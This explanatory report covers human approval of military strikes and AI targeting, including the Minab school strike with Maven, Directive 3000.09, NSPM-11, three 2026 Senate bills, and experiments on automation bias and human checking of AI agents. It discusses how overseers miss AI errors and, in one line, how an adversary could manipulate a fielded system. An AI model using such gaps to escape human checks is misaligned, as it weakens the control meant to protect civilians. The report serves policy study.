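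Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat, read the files on about 46 strikes and saw a "profound mismatch" between them and the government's legal opinion, The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon’s internal watchdog to probe US attacks on boats in the Caribbean*. The regional command paused the campaign in late June, partly to evaluate its procedures, and resumed it in August with new guidance on identifying boats, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s Goons Make Admission About His Big Crusade*. In a report that month, the Pentagon counted no civilians among the dead, according to Turse (2026) in *Total Whitewash*.

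In November the House voted 211 to 204 to send eight articles of impeachment against Hegseth to a committee rather than vote on the charges. Outlook India's *Pete Hegseth Impeachment* notes that Democrats could revive the articles after taking control of Congress in January. No public finding has yet settled whether Bradley needed Hegseth's approval for the second strike.

### The school in Minab, 2026

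On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The most detailed account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation.

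The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. New walls had separated it from the base by about 2017, and satellite images from 2018 show a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility when staff fed it into Maven, the Palantir software that helps plan strikes. The school came out as a recommended target for the first day.

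The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. In earlier wars, staff spent hours preparing target lists, but Maven reduced much of that work to minutes. Some staff at US Central Command expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the error. The company has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence on a target, which has already caught some anomalies.

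Fewer people were checking, too. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school. Such a review had become routine but was not compulsory, and might not have caught the mistake.

Press accounts do not say which office approved this target or whether a casualty threshold applied to it. A threshold might not have helped, because if the database lists a school as a military building, planners have no reason to expect many civilian deaths, and the threshold would not refer the strike to a higher office.

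Maven was reportedly running Claude at the time of the strike, although Trump had ordered agencies the day before to stop using Anthropic's products. In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March under a general from outside Central Command, as Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reported. A preliminary inquiry had already found that the coordinates came from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026). The full investigation had been almost complete for months by September, but the Pentagon had not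 released it by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

United Nations investigators published their own report in September. The Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reported that they found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and at Lamerd, where a strike killed 22 people. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reported that a White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

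The wrong entry was years old, so people working without Maven might also have hit the school. In 1999, long before such software existed, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of outdated maps and databases. But Maven's speed left less time to notice the mistake, and staff who trusted the software had less reason to look for one.

### Late answers, automatic approval and bad data

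Slow approval, the usual argument officials give for delegating strikes, was a serious problem in these cases only on 11 September and aboard B-59, where the captain could not reach Moscow at all. Hegseth had time for a long briefing before the boat strike and was available afterwards. At Minab the military had years to correct the database, and the government's own plan for the first day created the rush.

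Rumsfeld's record in Iraq is the clearest example of an approver who refused nothing, but 50 approvals in a row don't prove that he would have approved every request. If he had refused 6 percent of requests at random, he would still have had about a one in 20 chance of approving 50 in a row. His review could also have prevented harm without any refusals. Planners who knew the limit had a reason to choose a smaller bomb or attack at a different hour, and commanders may have dropped requests they expected him to refuse. To measure that effect, researchers would need the plans that staff changed or abandoned before he saw them, and none are public.

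Bad information did the most damage, and sending the decision to a higher office did little to correct it. Bush had the same faulty report about the farm as his advisers, and Cheney had the same projected track as his aides. Requiring a check of a second source would have done more good than requiring another approval. A recent satellite image or the analyst's 2019 note, for example, might have saved the school.

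### The decisions that left no record

These six cases can't show how often reserved decisions go wrong. They became public through disasters, leaks, opened archives and, for the Iraq figures, a general's remarks at a briefing. When a minister refuses a doubtful strike, or correctly approves one in five minutes, there is no disaster for reporters or an inquiry to investigate. Some failures must also be missing, especially strikes in remote places where the only witnesses died.

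The sample also leans heavily towards the United States, where legislators, courts and a free press can force the release of some documents. Russia and China have published almost nothing comparable about recent operations, so outsiders cannot tell whether their leaders refuse more or fewer requests than American leaders do.

A fair estimate would require a record of every request in a campaign, including those refused or withdrawn, with the time of each answer and what investigators later learned about the target. The inspector general's review of the boat strikes comes closer to providing such a record than most inquiries because it examines the process behind a whole campaign. The office has not said when it will finish.

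## Rules and bills on which AI uses need approval

US policy names the officials who must approve certain autonomous weapons before the armed forces develop them and again before they field them. No public rule requires a political leader to approve an attack just because software chose the target. In 2026 several senators introduced bills that would put parts of this policy into law. The bills differ on what needs approval, who should give it and whether Congress should vote.

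### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its central standard is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require anyone to judge each target. A commander who picks the area, the hours and the type of target for a drone swarm could arguably meet the standard without seeing any of the targets.

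The directive comes closest to regulating single attacks where it limits a weapon's engagements. The weapon must complete them within a time, an area and other constraints that match what its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator before it continues. This works much like a list entry, with a trigger (leaving the limits) and a default if no one responds (stopping). But the weapon needs only an operator's input to continue, and that operator may be a sergeant.

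The senior review applies to types of weapon. Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second-highest-ranking officer. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official. The reviewers check that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Before fielding, they also check that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A later version needs a new review at both stages if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially.

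Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks by materiel
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel

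"Materiel" means equipment rather than people, but equipment can have people inside, so a ship's gun that fires by itself at an attacking aircraft is engaging materiel even if the pilot dies. The exemption for crewed ships and bases makes sense because a gun may have only seconds to stop a missile and save the people there. The exemption for uncrewed vessels is harder to justify, since it lets a weapon fire without senior review to protect equipment alone.

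The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, mines or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion arguably exempts targeting software such as Maven, which CSIS wants the new version to cover.

In "cases of urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. Under a waiver, the standard on human judgement, the testing rules and the services' own legal reviews still apply, but the senior officials no longer check compliance with them. Congress included a section on "notification of waivers" in the defence act for fiscal 2026, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws.

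### How much the review has covered

In March 2019, more than six years after the directive was first issued, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The armed forces may have been building nothing outside the exemptions, or program managers may have kept their designs within the exemptions to avoid the review. The department has since said little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how many weapons the three officials have approved, or whether they have ever refused one.

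The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not follow the department's 2021 tenets for responsible AI, and that three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach those tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

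These answers matter for the directive, which requires the AI in weapons to follow a strategy that grew out of the 2021 tenets and monitoring to be in place before fielding. They do not show that anyone has violated the directive. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The updated directive must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and fit the memorandum's general policy of adopting AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum makes commanders accountable for protecting Americans' civil liberties, but it doesn't specify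 who must approve an autonomous attack or how much human judgement the attack needs.

The memorandum is more exact about suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or block the use of an AI system that troops depend on, which would rule out the control the Pentagon accused Anthropic of seeking. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An exception can last at most a year, and the agency head must personally report it in writing to two presidential assistants within 30 days. The public text therefore has close to a full list entry for keeping such a contractor, but no similar entry for letting software fire. A classified annex, also due within 90 days, may contain more.

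The same memorandum cancelled President Biden's 2024 directive on AI in national security and its associated guidance. That guidance had listed forbidden uses, including removing the human from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December no new directive was public, so the January 2023 text was still the latest public version. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a new text without releasing it. It published the 2023 directive on its website, so keeping the successor secret would be a marked change.

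The Pentagon is also reorganising the forces that will use these weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and an internal memo sets October 2027 as the target for initial capability. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo suggests the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the required legislation. The 2023 directive lists the organisations that must submit weapons for senior review, including the military departments and US Special Operations Command. If the new command will develop or buy weapons itself, the rewritten directive should add it to that list.

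### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

In April the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a revised targeting doctrine that goes further than the directive in discussing future autonomous systems. According to NDTV, a new chapter on the future of targeting warns that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Doctrine guides how staffs plan and fight but does not authorise weapons, so a completely autonomous system would still need the senior review unless it was exempt or had a waiver.

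The text also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever tools they use. It acknowledges that AI raises moral and legal dilemmas that call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it does not supply them. The rewritten directive would be the natural place for those guidelines.

Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could also prevent errors, for example by checking targets against public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. Such a check might have flagged the school in Minab.

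### Gillibrand's bill: approval before deployment

The most detailed bill is S. 4656, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, introduced on 2 June. It comes closer than the other bills to a reserved list for military AI. It would require the Secretary of Defense to treat six kinds of use as "high-consequence":

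- selecting targets for nuclear weapons, or carrying out their launch or detonation
- supporting decisions on lethal targeting, including by combining intelligence or recommending targets
- supporting cyber operations likely to have effects outside the department's own systems
- autonomous weapons, whether or not an operator supervises them
- analysing information about particular people inside the United States
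- any other use that the Secretary designates as a material risk, for example of death, unlawful force or "strategic surprise"

The last item is a catch-all clause that takes effect only if the Secretary uses it. The first item overlaps with an outright ban elsewhere in the bill, so no official could approve using AI to launch a nuclear weapon.

Before any of these uses began, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that the department had met eight requirements. They include realistic tests, a legal review, a record of the system's known weaknesses, fallback procedures, logs for investigators and monitoring after deployment. The Secretary would choose the official, who could not rank below an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Because the vice chairman is a serving officer, a general or admiral could approve a use without any civilian agreeing. The directive's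 senior review, by contrast, always needs two civilian under secretaries to agree.

The approval covers deployment, not each strike. If the official approved a target-recommending program in March, the program could recommend a thousand targets a day from April, and none would need that official's approval. The bill does require an accountable person or chain of people for each application, with the training to understand the system, the practical ability to stop it and a procedure for referring doubtful results to others, but it doesn't set their rank. A law like this would have covered Maven before the war with Iran, and the tests might have shown that the software passed on old records without a warning. But the law would not have required a higher office to approve the school in Minab as a target.

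The Secretary would have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before the first deployment of a category of application. In extraordinary circumstances, the Secretary could instead give notice up to 48 hours after deployment. The committees could not veto the deployment, although they could hold hearings or restrict funds. If "category" is read literally, the second and third targeting programs might need no notice, because the category would already be in use.

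The bill is much stricter on autonomous weapons. It bans the department from developing, buying, fielding or using them, with exceptions that mostly copy the directive's. It drops the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and adds one for intercepting surface-to-air missiles. The Secretary would have to certify to Congress, 30 days before fielding each excepted system, that it met conditions on testing, legal review and operator control.

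The department could field any other autonomous weapon only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. The Secretary would first submit a request explaining why a weapon with a human in the loop could not do the job, with a classified annex containing a plan to prevent unintended escalation. Members would then have 30 days to introduce the resolution, and a committee could hold it for at most 20 more days. The Senate would limit debate to ten hours, so a minority could not filibuster the resolution. Approval would expire after three years.

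The bill would have Congress approve a type of weapon, and Congress has a much stronger constitutional claim to that decision than to one about a strike. But the drafting needs work. The bill requires a resolution that names the system and its authorised missions, yet the wording it prescribes for the fast procedure has only one blank, for the date of the Secretary's request. With the details in a classified annex, the public could learn that Congress had approved an autonomous weapon but not what the weapon was for.

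### Slotkin's bill: three prohibitions and one waiver

Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan, introduced S. 4113, the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), on 17 March, less than three weeks after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. It would forbid the department to use AI

- to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon
- to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without an individual legal basis
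- in autonomous weapons that use lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision"

Only the last of these prohibitions has a waiver. The Secretary of Defense, "without delegation", could suspend it for one system for up to a year and renew the waiver for up to another year. The Secretary would have to certify in writing that extraordinary national security circumstances required the waiver and notify Congress within five days of issuing it.

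The bill's waiver provision is nearly a complete list entry, with an action, a named office, a bar on delegation and a time limit. Its weakness is in when a waiver is required, which depends on the word "appropriate". The bill takes that word from the directive, and neither defines it. Officials who consider the level of human judgement appropriate would therefore never need to ask the Secretary for a waiver.

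The certification must also show that the chance of the system doing something the commander did not intend is no higher than the documented error rate of trained operators performing an equivalent task in equivalent conditions. Suppose trained crews choose the wrong target in 2 percent of simulated attacks. To be 95 percent confident that a drone does no worse, testers would need 149 independent trials without an error, because 0.98 to the power of 149 is just under 0.05. If the crews' error rate were 0.1 percent, they would need about 3,000. Testers can run that many trials on a test range, but they can't easily reproduce an enemy who is trying to fool the drone in new ways.

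Drones that match the human error rate could also do more harm than the crews did if they attack more often. With ten times as many attacks, the same 2 percent error rate produces ten times as many mistakes. The requirement is still useful because it would make the armed forces measure how often their own people get targets wrong, which they would need to know before judging any machine.

Slotkin's bill would also require all other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to follow the directive as it stood on 25 January 2023. If the Pentagon loosened the directive, it would still have to follow the old text until Congress changed the law.

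### Schiff's bill: new targets and lost communications

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697), or HALO Act, would write the two-stage senior review into law and assign it to the same offices as the directive does. Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate on 8 June 2026. It would keep the directive's exemptions, except that defensive weapons would need the review if they covered densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure.

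The HALO Act defines autonomous weapons more broadly than the directive does. The directive covers weapons that can select *and* engage targets without further intervention, while the bill covers those that can identify, select *or* engage them. A missile that homes in by itself after a pilot aims it at one ship could count as autonomous under the bill's general definition. But the bill also describes homing on a selected target as semi-autonomous, so a court or a ministry lawyer would have to decide which description applied.

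Schiff's bill would also regulate what happens during an operation, which Gillibrand's and Slotkin's bills mostly don't. Weapons that use AI to recommend or engage targets would have to be designed to require a "designated commander" to review certain steps, including an attack on a target nobody had authorised and any material expansion of the area or the set of targets. These are good triggers for review because software can compare a target's position with an approved boundary.

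Under the bill, the designated commander is the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Read literally, that could mean the four-star head of US Central Command, who would have no time to review individual drone attacks. The bill also allows the commander to be accountable for a "class of engagements", which would let one officer answer for a whole campaign.

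The list of steps that need review also includes "actions contravening applicable law". Taken literally, this would let a commander approve illegal actions, although another section forbids any unlawful use of AI. Anyone who turned the list into software would have to notice the conflict and make unlawful attacks impossible to approve.

The clearest rule in Schiff's bill is that if a weapon on an uncrewed platform loses communications, it may attack only targets that an authorised operator has already selected. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 had a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons, but the 2023 version left it out. The bill would extend the rule to autonomous weapons. A program could apply it by default whenever contact is lost, without interpreting anything.

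The HALO Act would also remove one of the main military reasons for building autonomous weapons. CSIS calls the link to a human operator the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems, because jamming, terrain or distance can cut it. Under the act, a drone hunting for air-defence radars behind enemy lines would have to stop choosing targets as soon as the enemy jammed its link.

### The rules and bills compared

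| Text | What needs approval | Level | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapons outside four exemptions | Type of weapon, before development and before fielding | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman, together; the deputy secretary may waive the review |
| Gillibrand, S. 4656 | High-consequence uses of AI | Deployment | One official, at least an under secretary or the vice chairman |
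| Gillibrand, S. 4656 | Autonomous weapons outside the bill's exceptions | Type of weapon and its missions | Congress, by joint resolution, for three years |
| Slotkin, S. 4113 | Autonomous lethal force without appropriate human judgement and supervision | One weapon system, for up to a year | The Secretary of Defense only |
| Schiff, S. 4697 | Autonomous weapons outside the exemptions | Type of weapon, before development and before fielding | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman, together |
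| Schiff, S. 4697 | Unauthorised targets; a wider area or target set | Mission or strike | The designated commander |

A swarm of drones that searches a valley for artillery and attacks any guns it finds would face different limits under the directive and each bill. Under the directive, three officials review the design twice, and commanders may then use the swarm within the limits of the approval. Gillibrand's bill would forbid the swarm until Congress passed a resolution, because it is an offensive weapon. Slotkin's would allow it if the department considered the human judgement and supervision appropriate, and otherwise only with the Secretary's waiver. Schiff's would let the swarm fly after the senior review, but a commander would have to approve any extension into the next valley, and the drones could not pick new targets if they lost contact.

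None of the bills requires a minister or the president to approve a strike. The highest official that any of them involves in a single attack is a military commander. A senator who wanted the Secretary to approve some autonomous attacks, as the casualty threshold required in Iraq, would have to draft a new bill.

### Where the legislation stands

All three bills went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their sponsors are Democrats in a Republican-controlled Congress, and the bills will lapse if they have not passed when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The same is true of a House proposal, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. Democrats will control the next Congress and could reintroduce all four, but President Trump could veto them.

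The annual defence act is the more likely route, since Congress passes one every year and presidents rarely want to block it. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that the Senate committee has approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons for fiscal 2027. The committee's text is not law, and negotiators from the two chambers often drop or soften such provisions. In early December the final text still seemed unsettled. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described doubts about whether the act would support even the Autonomous Warfare Command, one of Hegseth's priorities.

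### Other governments and the talks in Geneva

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits before launch. The British standard, like the American one, therefore doesn't require anyone to approve each target.

France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but has not ruled out partly autonomous ones that can take some decisions within limits set by a commander. China has supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons since it described that category in a 2022 paper. The features it listed include having no human control throughout the task and being impossible to switch off. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China little. Russia opposes a new treaty and resists terms such as "meaningful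 human control", as its position on nuclear weapons also shows.

More than 50 states have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. It calls for senior officials to oversee the development and deployment of "high-consequence applications", a phrase close to the one in Gillibrand's bill. The declaration is not binding, and each government decides which officials and applications it covers.

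States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They work by consensus, so Russia or the United States alone can block agreement. Many participants favour banning autonomous weapons that nobody can adequately control and regulating the rest. The talks resumed in March 2026, days after the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits, under a mandate that ran to a review conference scheduled for that November.

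Frustrated governments have also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further consultations in New York, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed. The United States joined the opponents the following year. The Assembly can't bind its members, but it could host treaty negotiations even if the military powers stay out, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who has called lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", had urged states to agree on a binding treaty by 2026.

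A treaty on autonomous weapons would not necessarily reserve any decisions for political leaders. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting others by target, place, duration and scale. These rules would govern what a weapon may do, but a government that accepted them would still have to decide which permitted attacks need a minister's approval.

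### Speed, vague words and enemies without limits

Hegseth announced the new command, complaining that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. His September memorandum on counter-drone equipment shows how he wants approvals to work. ExecutiveGov reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, that legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need, and that every refusal needs a signed explanation. Having to explain a refusal gives an official who has doubts a reason to approve anyway.

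The argument from speed combines two delays: the seconds or minutes a crew loses waiting for permission to fire, and the months a program loses while officials review it. Most of the approvals in these bills come before deployment, so they would not slow a crew in battle. The main exceptions are Schiff's rules on new targets and lost communications. The weapons with the least time to react are defensive, and the directive and all three bills largely exempt them.

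Delay in development is a more serious objection. CSIS found that a single strike by a small piloted drone in Ukraine can occupy three to six people, and that both sides are turning to software to reduce that number. Engineers have to change the software each time the enemy changes its jamming or decoys. A substantial change needs a new senior review under the directive, and if reviews take months, American drones could reach the front with software that the enemy has already learned to defeat. More staff might speed up the reviews, or approvals might state in advance how much engineers may change. Removing the review would be quicker but would also remove the main check on changes that go wrong.

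CSIS also argues that Russia is already learning from autonomous weapons in Ukraine, without Western ethical and regulatory limits, and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". Restraint clearly puts one side at a disadvantage if the other side's weapons work better as a result. But CSIS concludes that no country has yet fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, though Russia's V2U has come closest. There is therefore still little evidence that unrestricted states gain an advantage from full autonomy. CSIS recommends starting in training and exercises, where mistakes are less likely to kill civilians. None of the three bills would stop the department from experimenting there with semi-autonomous systems.

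Critics think the existing limits are too loose. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the rejection of Anthropic's terms as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses NSPM-11 of paying only "lip service" to constitutional rights. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the same change more neutrally, as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption.

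Campaigners want "meaningful human control" to replace "appropriate levels of human judgment". The change would do little by itself, because neither phrase specifies which decision a person must make or who that person is. Vague wording does have the advantage that a single directive can cover both a ship's gun and a swarm of drones. A rule or bill could keep a general standard for design and add a short list of specific actions that need a named person's approval. Schiff tries to do this in his bill, but it names the wrong person.

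American interests alone can support the case for stricter rules, even without sympathy for the enemy's civilians. In a June 2026 letter about the 90-day rewrite, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would keep autonomous weapons from killing American troops. He also warned that an accident could lead a host country to restrict American bases or overflights. That gives an adversary a reason to cause an accident by manipulating a system the Pentagon fielded in a hurry.

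## Experiments on human approval and AI advice

The Pentagon's directive and the senators' bills are based on the assumption that requiring a person to approve a decision improves it. An approver might catch errors, slow an escalating crisis, or be someone the public can hold responsible, but evidence for one of these benefits is not evidence for the others. For example, an officer who signs every request without reading it catches no errors, but a court martial can still punish them.

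Most of the experiments study errors by testing how people respond to advice from software. None of those described here compares the same decisions with and without a required approval, so they give only indirect evidence of how much approval reduces wrong actions. Applying the reserve-or-delegate rule requires knowing the size of that reduction.

### Trusting software too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject such advice even when it is reliable. Both have led to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?*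 (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could keep or change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

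Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. They switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds, but those rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the difference can't be attributed to time pressure alone. People with a moderate background in AI relied on its advice most, with an estimated 25 percent chance of switching after receiving it, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most.

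However, changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers on the five practice questions, barely better than guessing, so it would have made sense for many of them to take advice from a well-tested source.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 percent of these trials, and civilians in 9.0 percent. These figures include trials with correct advice, about half of the total, in which the AI could not mislead anyone. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2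 percent for civilians.

The results are good evidence that the cadets resisted wrong advice better than the civilians, but weaker evidence that their training was the reason. The cadets were already much better at the task, answering 77 percent of the practice questions correctly against the civilians' 52 percent. The gap in resisting wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI. But the civilians took the test in 2022, came from nine countries and had not chosen a military career.

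The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and it treats this as evidence of widespread aversion. That figure is probably misleading because the count seems to include trials where the advice agreed with the first answer. The paper describes counting only trials where the advice contradicted the first answer, but its 516 cadet trials are close to the 524 expected for all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, with a four in nine chance of AI advice). A cadet who had the right answer and kept it when the software agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice.

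The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is reasonable if the description is accurate, but it makes an approver easier to mislead if a supplier or program office exaggerates the testing.

### Israeli soldiers and Australian trainees

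In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross used a replica of a real AI system that recommends targets. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no automation bias.

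The result counts against the common prediction that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. But participants' willingness to approve strikes doesn't show whether they approved the right ones. Those who distrusted the software might have refused good recommendations as well as bad ones. The questions were also hypothetical, and participants weren't under pressure from a commander waiting for the next target.

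Early reports from the war in Gaza described Israeli operators who had only seconds to check each person flagged by Lavender, a system that searches records for suspected combatants. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the important human decision was setting that level, which an approver checking one name at a time could not change.

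In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested whether software could help people decide when to shoot. The Australian researchers showed 81 trainee officers short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops. The trainees controlled a simulated remote weapon and could fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some films had correct or incorrect labels like those an AI vision system might add, and others had none.

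The labels made no statistically significant difference. In one set of films, the trainees were much more likely to decide wrongly when the stranger carried a camera instead of a rifle, but even then correct labels did not measurably help. With 81 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had also warned all the participants that labels might be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the software. Such a warning could reduce an approver's automation bias, but it could also make good software useless.

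### Explanations, workload and checking

Explanations seem to make people trust AI more, which is useful only if the AI is right. In the Israeli study, more detailed information removed the gap between approvals of human and AI recommendations. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of civilians checking the work of AI agents. Participants missed small but important errors when the display listed every step the agent had taken. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

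A defence ministry that tests a new approval screen should therefore plant errors in some of the requests and count how many the approvers find. Asking approvers whether they liked the explanations or felt more confident would not show whether the screen works.

People can also misunderstand the job of checking. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), computer scientists and psychologists had to oversee an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by regrading every test themselves. Some later suggested concentrating on doubtful cases, such as an unusual answer or a failing mark. A minister cannot repeat a targeting staff's work, so the approval request has to state what is unusual about the strike.

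The number of targets also affects how long an approver can spend on each. Shereshevsky gives the example of an AI system that produces 50 targets a day, when a human staff might have found 100 in a year. An approver working ten hours without a break would have 12 minutes for each target. AI software can also reduce the number of people who might notice a mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite an American corps in which 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

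Accurate software can make its rare errors harder to catch. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. An approver who has seen 500 correct recommendations has good reason to expect another, and may stop checking for errors.

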